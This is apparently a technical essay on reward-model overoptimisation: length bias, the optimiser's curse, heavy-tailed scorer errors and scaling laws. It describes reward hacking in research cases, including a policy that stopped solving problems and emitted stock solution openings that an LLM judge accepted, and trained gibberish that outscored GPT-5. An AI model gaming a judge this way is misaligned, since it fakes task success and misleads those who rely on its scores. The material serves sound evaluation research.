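To find longer answers, Christian and colleagues ran their gradient-guided search on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They kept the one-word question but searched for answers of two or three tokens. The search again returned "LIFE" and "LOVE", now with the asterisks that produce bold type. These answers scored 9.4 and 9.0, twice the score of the best single token.

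If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 4.9 means about 99 in 100 raters would prefer a bold "LIFE" to a plain "LOVE". Real raters are unlikely to care that much about bold type. The reward model's training data probably contained a lot of bold text in answers that people liked for other reasons, and few or no answers that consisted of a single bold word.

The result also shows that this model doesn't simply average fixed token weights. Such an average can't give any text a higher score than its best single token, but this model's scores easily exceeded that limit with tokens that add formatting and punctuation but no meaning. The model gave higher scores to text with more tokens even though the question asked for one word.

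Scores did not keep rising at the same rate as the texts got longer. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever without "in one word", a search over roughly twenty tokens reached 9.7, only 0.3 higher with about seven times as many tokens. The winning text announces an ultimate answer, praises authentic love and cheerfully greets a friend, all in broken grammar. Another search, which started from a sentence about how the best thing is subjective, reached 9.3 with a garbled text that also denies there is a universal best thing and then congratulates the reader. The comparison with the shorter texts is imperfect because these two answered a slightly different question, and a gradient-guided search can miss better texts at any length.

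### Answers that only announce a solution

In the searches so far, the researchers set the length of the text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy could vary the length, and it produced short outputs.

The policy was learning to solve problems with known answers, and the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the policy's reply, then output yes for a reward of 1 or no for a reward of 0. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the original policy rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and produced only stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct.

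A short reply can take over in this way without scoring higher than a full solution, if the judge accepts it more often. Suppose the policy can solve 60% of the problems, but the judge accepts a stock opening 90% of the time. The opening then earns an average reward of 0.9, and an honest attempt earns about 0.6. Adding text to an accepted opening can't raise its reward, because the maximum is 1.

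To see how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten replies with no content, either punctuation or stock openings in several languages. They submitted these as answers to five sets of questions and counted how often each of twelve judges from 2024 and 2025 accepted them. For some judges, they also measured agreement with human markers on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

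| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for any one reply and question set | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

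Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% of the empty replies, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Qwen2.5 72B, the judge from the failed run, agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary answers but accepted two thirds of the empty ones. A test on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, because the policy's ordinary answers were real attempts to solve the questions.

Larger judges weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty replies but hardly agreed with people. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced rejecting empty replies with agreeing with people, and the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

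Hiding the question from the judge helped much more on mathematics than on open-ended reasoning. On a set of school problems, the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. One possible reason for the errors is that a strong model works out the answer when it sees the question, finds that its result matches the correct answer, and writes yes without checking the reply closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because on open-ended reasoning questions the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

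Zhao and colleagues fixed this by adding examples to an existing training set of 160,000 marked answers. For 20,000 of its questions, they had another model write a solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the empty replies. The ten test replies were not in the training set, so the judge hadn't memorised them.

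Most of the improvement, though, may have come from the original 160,000 examples. A judge with the same base model, trained on those alone, accepted only 1.1%. The trained judges also used a different prompt from the general-purpose models, so training may not account for the whole difference. Adding the truncated answers helped most in the worst case, where it cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case matters most in a long training run, because a policy that finds one reliable empty reply can use it for every question.

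### Uniform summaries close to a length limit

An earlier case shows that uniform text needn't be short. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a policy against it with PPO. The reward included a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

A policy trained too far against the reward model wrote summaries that were nearly all variants of one phrase. They complained about somebody stubbornly putting something off, then added the same rude, misspelt plea to change a policy. But the summaries were long for the task, which set a limit of 48 tokens, and they still gave a rough idea of what each post was about. The reward model evidently scored the phrase highly wherever it appeared, while still giving some reward for mentioning the post's content.

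The policies that Stiennon and colleagues considered successful had also drifted towards longer summaries. The researchers had expected this and used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Length still explained about a third of the advantage that their larger model gained from human feedback over ordinary training. Correcting for length lowered that model's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%.

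The raters probably wanted some of this drift. The summaries improved most in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information they included, and including more information takes more words. A reward model trained on such choices will correctly learn that longer summaries tend to win. It may not learn when a summary is long enough, because the comparisons contain few summaries beyond the limit.

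### Gibberish that beats GPT-5

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a top-scoring text that is long. It used GRPO to train language models against two reward models, with no penalty for moving away from normal text. The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2. In both settings, a fixed scrambling turned the generator's sentences into gibberish before the reward model scored them, so the search was outside ordinary language from the start.

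The resulting text mixes scraps of many languages with pieces of program code, and repeats a few of them over and over. Zhang and colleagues compared its scores with those of GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts, and with those of tokens drawn at random:

| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
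|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Trained gibberish, first setting | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, second setting | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

If the scores are interpreted using the Bradley–Terry model, a 16-point lead for the gibberish means that about one rater in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story 30.6 and a string of repeated code terms 43.75.

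Random tokens scored poorly, so the reward model doesn't give text a high score just because it is unfamiliar. In the second setting, the scrambled text averaged −18.15 before training, and about 1% of it beat GPT-5. Training then raised the average by more than 60 points, using only the scores. Nearly all meaningless text gets a low score, but the reward model scores some of it far too highly, and a policy trained for long enough can find it.

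Testing the scorer on random gibberish would have missed these regions, just as testing on ordinary answers missed the empty replies, so finding out how a scorer behaves at its maximum requires searching for that maximum.

### Where the gibberish gets its score

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the texts from the first setting at multiples of 256 tokens and scored the results. The shortest texts scored below zero, and longer ones had modest positive scores that fluctuated with length. At 1,792 tokens the average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's 17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens it was above 30.

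Simple pooling rules don't predict such a jump. If the scorer added up a fixed weight for each token of a repetitive text, a text cut to seven eighths of its length would keep about seven eighths of its score, or 29 points, but the reward model gave it 7. If the scorer averaged the weights, the score would hardly change.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the reward model needs a text of about 2,000 tokens before it gives a very high score. During training, replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the policy received a reward only for the whole text. Cutting off the end shortens the text but also removes whatever the last 256 tokens contain. If the policy had learned to put something especially rewarding there, the scores would look the same. Scoring the last piece alone, or attaching it to a shorter text, would separate the two explanations. The researchers scored shortened texts only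 for the first setting and the Llama-based model, so the second setting's higher-scoring texts may not depend on length in the same way.

### Length bias in ordinary answers

Gibberish is an extreme case, but reward models can also favor longer answers when the text is normal. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues argued in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that reward models were the root cause of language models' answers getting longer. Christian and colleagues note that the bias tends to appear even after developers balance the lengths in the training data.

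Recent measurements are less one-sided. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the original and expanded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

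The table gives the results and the correlations between length and score. A correlation of 1 means longer answers always score higher, 0 means there is no relation, and a negative value means longer answers tend to score lower.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Correlation across different prompts | Correlation within a prompt, general requests | Correlation within a prompt, school maths |
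|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, favored long answers. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of about the same length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. They scored a concise correct answer above a wrong one in 75 to 85% of cases, but did so 7 to 25 percentage points less often when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Some of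 the drop could be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes, but a verbose correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

Across the prompts in RewardBench 2, scores from all five models still correlate positively with length. These correlations are hard to interpret because they mix answers to many different prompts. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for the capital of France, and the essays might also happen to score higher. The correlation would then be positive even if length had no effect on how the reward model scored one essay relative to another.

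A selector compares candidates for a single prompt, so the last two columns matter more. Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score within each set. For general requests, four of the five models slightly favoured longer answers and one favoured shorter ones. On school mathematics, only DeBERTa had a clear preference. The choice of measure matters a lot for the AllenAI model, whose correlation was 0.37 across prompts and −0.06 within them.

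A correlation of 0.13 between score and length has a modest effect on best-of-n. If score and length are linearly related, the number of standard deviations by which the winner's expected length exceeds the average is the correlation times the number by which its score does. The best of 64 candidates scores about 2.34 standard deviations above average, so it would be about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. If the answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, that is about 30 extra words. For DeBERTa on mathematics, it would be about 70.

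### What decides whether the winner is short or long

A reward model's length bias on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its highest-scoring text. The Llama-based Skywork model, which appears in both 2026 studies, marked down long correct answers to school problems but gave its highest scores to gibberish of up to 2,048 tokens. The Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters did the same.

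The form of the reward probably affects how long the outputs become. The policies in Zhao's failed run and in Zhang's experiments could both stop writing at any point, but Zhao's outputs became short and Zhang's became long. Zhao's judge returned only yes or no, so a few accepted words scored as high as a complete solution. Zhang's reward models returned a number with no upper limit, so the policy could always gain by finding a slightly better text, however long. The two studies also differ in their tasks and in the kind of text the judge read, so they don't prove that the reward's form caused the difference.

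Length limits determined roughly how long the long winners were. Stiennon's policy produced gradually longer texts within a range of a few dozen tokens, and Zhang's texts scored high only near the maximum length allowed in training. With a higher limit, either policy might have written more. If a system limits posts to 100 tokens, its log can't show whether its selector would have scored posts of 1,000 tokens higher.

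Training data can make a scorer favor longer or shorter text. The older DeBERTa model rewards length, and models trained on data chosen to prevent this penalize length instead. The base model also matters. The three Skywork models in Fein's tests share a training procedure but have different base models, and their penalty for a verbose correct answer ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 percentage points.

The prompt also changes which response scores highest and how high that score can be. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever in one word, their search over two or three tokens found "regret" and "despair". These answer the question as well as the top-scoring responses for the greatest thing ever, but they scored about half as much, at 4.6 and 3.4.

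The content of the extra words can matter more than their number. Fein and colleagues found that putting a short expression of doubt before correct answers to several sets of questions reduced how often those answers beat wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percentage points. For Christian's small Gemma model, a pair of asterisks had roughly doubled the score. A scorer with both biases would rate a longer answer higher if the extra tokens were bold type, but lower if they were honest hedging.

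Finally, the search method limits which of these preferences can appear in the results. Exhaustive search and token swaps fix the length in advance. With best-of-n, a mild length bias makes the winners only slightly longer or shorter. Policy training can change the generator itself, so after each update the same bias acts on a new and more extreme set of candidates.

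## Why the top score in a large pool overstates quality

Suppose a fixed scorer has rated 10,000 candidates for the same prompt. It isn't biased toward short or long text, and it overrates candidates as often as it underrates them. Its top score will still usually be too high, because an overrated candidate is more likely to come first. If the scorer's errors are larger for one kind of text, those errors can also put that kind of text first.

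### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

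The curse doesn't require normal errors or independent ones. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most as high as B's, so

estimate(W) − value(W) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B)

If the estimates are unbiased, the right side averages zero, so the left side averages zero or more.

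The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same error distribution. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a scorer overrates every candidate for a prompt by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and choosing the top candidate adds no further overestimate.

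For a pool of texts, the simplest model is

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both have a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 10,000 is expected to score 3.85 × √2, or 5.45. How much of that is quality? When both parts are normal with mean 0, the expected quality of a text with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

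Here the two variances are equal, so half of any score is quality and half is luck.

| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality of that text | Expected quality with an error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The top score is twice the text's expected quality. But a text with a quality of 2.72 is still better than 99.7% of the pool, and the expected quality rises with every added candidate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same equation and draw the same conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If independent normal error is the only problem, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The curse alone therefore can't explain a top text that is worse than an ordinary one.

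Noisy scores can do harm when they lead a selector to replace what it already has with something worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, a small test scores them, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the test measures the difference with a standard error of 2 points. The rewrite will pass about 16% of the time, and when it passes it will appear to gain about 1 point on average. A selector like Frank's doesn't face this risk, because it has to publish one of its candidates and has no current version to replace.

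In these experiments, the top score overstated quality much more when the test was small. When Hu and Tang picked the winning rewrite using 16 questions and then checked it on others, it kept only 1 to 51% of its lead over the average of its batch. At the end of a full run, the test score exceeded the real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

### Small samples at both extremes

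A short text is also a small sample. If a score is an average over n tokens with independent values, its standard deviation is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single token's value. Abraham de Moivre published this rule in 1730. If each token has a random merit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the score is 0.45 for a five-token text and 0.10 for a hundred-token text. The best of 1,000 five-token texts then scores about 1.45 on average, while the best of 1,000 hundred-token texts scores about 0.32. A hundred-token text would have to be more than 14 standard deviations above the mean to match the best short one.

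In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) collects cases in which people overlooked this rule. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are the counties with the highest rates. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the rate from among the lowest in the country to among the highest, so the low rates don't show on their own that country life is healthy.

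Schools show the same pattern. Wainer and a colleague studied fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. But so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. Average fifth-grade scores hardly changed with school size, and among eleventh-graders the larger schools did better. Before this analysis, foundations had spent heavily on splitting large schools into smaller ones, partly because small schools were so common at the top of the rankings.

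This suggests looking at the lowest scores in a log of texts as well as the highest. If short texts are overrepresented at both ends, their scores probably vary more. If they are overrepresented only at the top, probably either the scorer is biased toward them or they are better.

When a scorer sums over tokens, long texts get most of the highest and lowest scores. If each token's merit is an independent standard normal draw, the sum of n merits has a standard deviation of √n, so the best of 1,000 five-token texts totals about 7.2 and the best of 1,000 hundred-token texts about 32.

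If a text's quality is the average merit of its tokens, the scores contain no error, and the winning five-token text is the best in the log. But if each token is only a noisy clue to how much readers will like the whole text, the short text's score is based on five clues and the long one's on a hundred, so the short text's score is mostly luck.

### A short text that beats a better long one

A hypothetical log holds 5,000 short texts and 5,000 long ones. In both groups, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is unbiased for both, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on short texts and 0.5 on long ones. The expected maximum of 5,000 standard normal draws is about 3.68.

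| | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | √(1 + 4) = 2.24 | √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 |
| Expected top score | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of a score that is quality | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Expected quality of the top text | 1.65 | 3.29 |

The top-scoring text in the whole log is almost certain to be a short one with an expected quality of 1.65, although the log contains a long text with an expected quality of 3.29. About 165 short texts outscore the best long text, so the first fifty entries in the ranking are almost certain to be all short. The scorer gives short and long texts the same average score, but someone who read only those fifty entries might conclude that it favors short texts.

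Within each group, the winner's expected score is 3.68 × √(1 + σ²) and its expected quality is 3.68 / √(1 + σ²), where σ is now the standard deviation of the error. A larger σ therefore raises the winner's expected score and lowers its expected quality by the same factor.

A short text can rank first even if short texts are worse on average. If their quality averaged −1 instead of 0, the top short text would still score about 7.2 and rank first by a wide margin, with an expected quality of 0.65. The arithmetic doesn't depend on length. If the scorer makes its larger errors on long texts, the top result will be an overrated long text, and a better short one will be about 165 places further down.

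### What a calibrated scorer would do

A good objection to this example is that a scorer whose errors on short texts have a standard deviation of 2 shouldn't give one of them a score of 8.2, because quality that high almost never occurs. A well-trained scorer would have learned to move the scores of short texts towards the average, because they contain little evidence of their quality.

Smith and Winkler propose this correction. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how good the options are likely to be, and combines it with each noisy estimate to get an expected value. For normal distributions, this means multiplying each score by the share of score variance that comes from quality. The top short text drops from 8.2 to 1.65 and the top long text from 4.1 to 3.29, so the long text now ranks first. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the winner's corrected estimate no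 longer overstates its value on average. In his notes, Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions.

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. If all candidates have errors of the same size, shrinkage multiplies every score by the same factor, so it makes the winner's score more accurate without changing the winner. It changes the choice only when the errors differ in size. Hu and Tang estimated the factor from the models' answers to individual questions. Shrinking the winners' measured leads brought their average to within 0.6 points of the real average; without shrinkage, the gap was 5.0 points for the 16-question test. But none of the acceptance rules they tested, including rules built on the same idea, gave better results over complete runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

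The objection is partly right about learned scorers. A classifier that fits its yes-or-no labels well will give an uninformative four-word post a probability close to the overall share of yes labels. Its scores should therefore vary less among texts that are hard to score accurately. In the example, the shrunken scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 for short texts and 0.89 for long ones, so the extreme scores tend to go to the long texts, which are scored most accurately.

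But the scorer can make this adjustment only if its score can depend on the amount of evidence in the text. A scorer that averages fixed word weights gives the same score to a single "love" as to a thousand of them. A transformer can learn to score them differently if its training data contains enough short texts.

The scorer must also be calibrated separately for short and long texts. In the example, about 99 in 100 texts that score near 4.1 are short, so the average quality at that score is about 0.85. Texts that score near 8.2 are all short, and their quality averages 1.65. A scorer that returned 0.85 and 1.65 instead of 4.1 and 8.2 would be correct on average at both levels and would pass a check on the whole log, but it would still rank the overrated short text above the better long one.

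*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about research in which one statistical model both chooses a policy and estimates how much the policy will help. Very few of 53 surveyed papers corrected for the winner's curse. Others defended their estimates by pointing out that the model was accurate, stable, calibrated or trained on separate data. None of these properties ruled out imaginary gains, even when the data came from a randomised trial.

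Many real scorers have not been calibrated for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) removed the estimated effect of length from the scores of 33 trained reward models, which improved nearly all of them on RewardBench. This correction shifts the average score at each length but does nothing about scores that vary too widely around that average. Still, a model with the wrong average at a given length probably also fails to adjust its scores correctly for how reliable they are at that length.

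### Do scorers make larger errors on short text?

The example assumes that a scorer makes larger errors on shorter texts, and the evidence for this comes mostly from related tasks. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) gives the most direct evidence. GPT-4 read short descriptions of events and predicted how the people who had lived through them rated the experience. Its errors were larger for shorter descriptions, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between length and error. For human readers, the correlation was −0.75. Much of the error therefore comes from the descriptions themselves, which leave out what a reader would need to know.

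Detectors of machine-written text also have difficulty with short texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), human texts that the detector misclassified as machine-written averaged 221 words, while those it correctly classified averaged 421. Machine-written texts that it misclassified as human averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it correctly classified.

Whether short texts reach the top of a log depends on how widely their scores vary. Large errors alone aren't enough, because a scorer could make large errors and still keep its scores close to the average. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that detectors' scores for human text vary more as the text gets shorter, whereas a calibrated scorer's should vary less. The detectors in its experiments weren't trained on the task, so they had no chance to learn shrinkage. The paper proposes a separate threshold for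 each range of lengths, and no verdict when the text is too short.

Other results suggest that scorers make more errors on long text. *Pre-train, Interact, Fine-tune* (2019) grouped Yelp reviews by length and found the fewest classification errors in the second-shortest group. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested scorers on answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each answer, inserted false or harmful statements into one and harmless counterparts into the other, at one per thousand tokens, and checked which copy the scorer preferred. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, generally became less accurate as the answers got longer, and it was worst at detecting errors in the middle. A Skywork reward model that returns a single number was fairly robust to length but detected errors more reliably near the end. With a judge like GPT-4o, an overrated winner from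 a pool of such answers is more likely to be one of the longest.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) shows that a reward model's error varies in size from text to text. The researchers trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores, which ran from 1 to 20. The ten scores for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2, but the models agreed closely on some answers and disagreed widely on others. Part of the disagreement was harmless, since a model that scores every answer a point higher still ranks them the same way. The paper doesn't relate the disagreement to length. A developer could test for that relationship by retraining a selector a few times and comparing the copies' scores, which would be better evidence about that selector than any of these studies.

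### Rare, enormous errors

A larger pool always helps when the scorer's errors are normally distributed, but it can hurt when a few errors are enormous. Suppose a scorer is exact for 999 texts in 1,000 and gives the remaining one a huge random bonus. The bonuses vary so much in size that the text with the largest bonus always wins, whatever its quality. With 10 candidates, the pool rarely contains such a text, and the winner's expected quality is 1.52. This rises to 2.27 with 100 candidates, then falls to 1.19 with 1,000 and to practically 0, the average of the pool, with 10,000.

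Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. Lognormal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Four of their theorems are about KL divergence, which developers often limit during training to keep the policy close to the original. The other two are about selection, and describe what happens when one accepts only texts that score above a threshold and keeps raising it:

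- If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the accepted texts falls back to the average of the pool. The selection achieves nothing.
- If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted texts grows without limit.

A text can get a very high score because it is extremely good or because the scorer greatly overestimates its quality. When such extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, nearly every text above a high threshold is an ordinary text with an extreme error.

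Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. For one of them, Starling 7B, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, though the result was ambiguous. They also ran a gradient-guided search similar to GCG, which found only modest rewards. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, which is reassuring for pools of ordinary candidates. But 30,000 samples provide little information about texts rarer than one in 30,000. The trained gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers scored far outside the range for random tokens, and no pool of that size would have contained it.

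Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the top-scoring text is good if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad texts. For mediocre texts, with a quality between −1 and 1, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. In a pool of 10,000, the best text has a quality of about 3.85 and gets exactly that score, but about 200 mediocre texts score higher. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected quality as the score threshold rises, but the limit is actually 1, because the texts that pass a very high threshold are mostly mediocre ones with a quality near 1.) As with the short and long texts, unbiased errors distort the ranking because they are larger for some texts than for others.

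### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how real quality changes as selection by a flawed scorer gets stricter. Human ratings of so many texts would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they selected answers by their proxy scores and measured the quality of the selected answers by their gold scores.

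The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the curves fitted two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Beyond that point, more candidates make the result worse. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take 200 billion candidates, more than anyone could sample. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

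The optimiser's curse accounts for the α term but not for β. In the earlier model with equal variances, the winner's expected quality divided by d is 0.92 for 10 candidates and 0.95 for 10,000, so quality rises almost linearly with d and never turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, they suggest that a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

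Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had no measurable benefit over stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation, so length bias was not the whole cause in those experiments.

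Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran a larger test in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all the numbers of candidates tested. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation between proxies, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not fit.

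Their theory explains why extra data helps so slowly. If qualities are independent normal draws, M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and carry no information about any other text. A selector can do no better than pick the highest of those 2M draws, which is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Even in the most favourable case, where every comparison helps with every prompt, this ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The theory also implies that the number of candidates sampled should grow no faster than the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. A developer who goes from 1,000 candidates to a million without adding comparisons is mostly selecting for the scorer's errors.

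In these experiments, choosing the highest-scoring answer behaved much like choosing among normally distributed values using noisy scores, which is the model behind the optimiser's curse. But the gold standard was also a reward model, and the candidates were ordinary answers from one language model. The results therefore don't cover faults that the proxy and gold models share, or texts that would never appear among 8,192 sampled answers.

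How well best-of-n performs also depends on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an alternative. They prove that, under mild conditions, no method can achieve a higher win rate than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, but that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking, where an answer scores highly by exploiting the scorer's flaws.

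## Why scores in a log cannot be compared directly

In best-of-n, one generator writes all the candidates for one prompt under one length limit, and one scorer grades them within minutes. A log covers months or years, and in that time developers replace the generator, retrain the scorer and change the length limit. The prompts also differ from entry to entry. Each stored score was only meant to rank a text against the few others in its batch, and it may be sound for that purpose. Sorting the whole log by score compares texts from different batches, and a high score may reflect the batch more than the text.

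### Two scorer versions in one log

Suppose a log holds 10,000 candidates. Version 1 of the scorer graded 9,000 of them and version 2 graded the other 1,000. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Average score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Expected top score | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Top score, in standard deviations above the version's own average | 3.8 | 3.2 |

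The highest score in the log almost certainly comes from version 2 of the scorer. About 48 of the texts it graded score higher than version 1's highest-scoring text, so anyone who reads only the top of the ranking sees no texts from version 1's period. But if the candidates from both periods were equally good and one scorer had graded them all, the top text would come from version 1's period nine times in ten.

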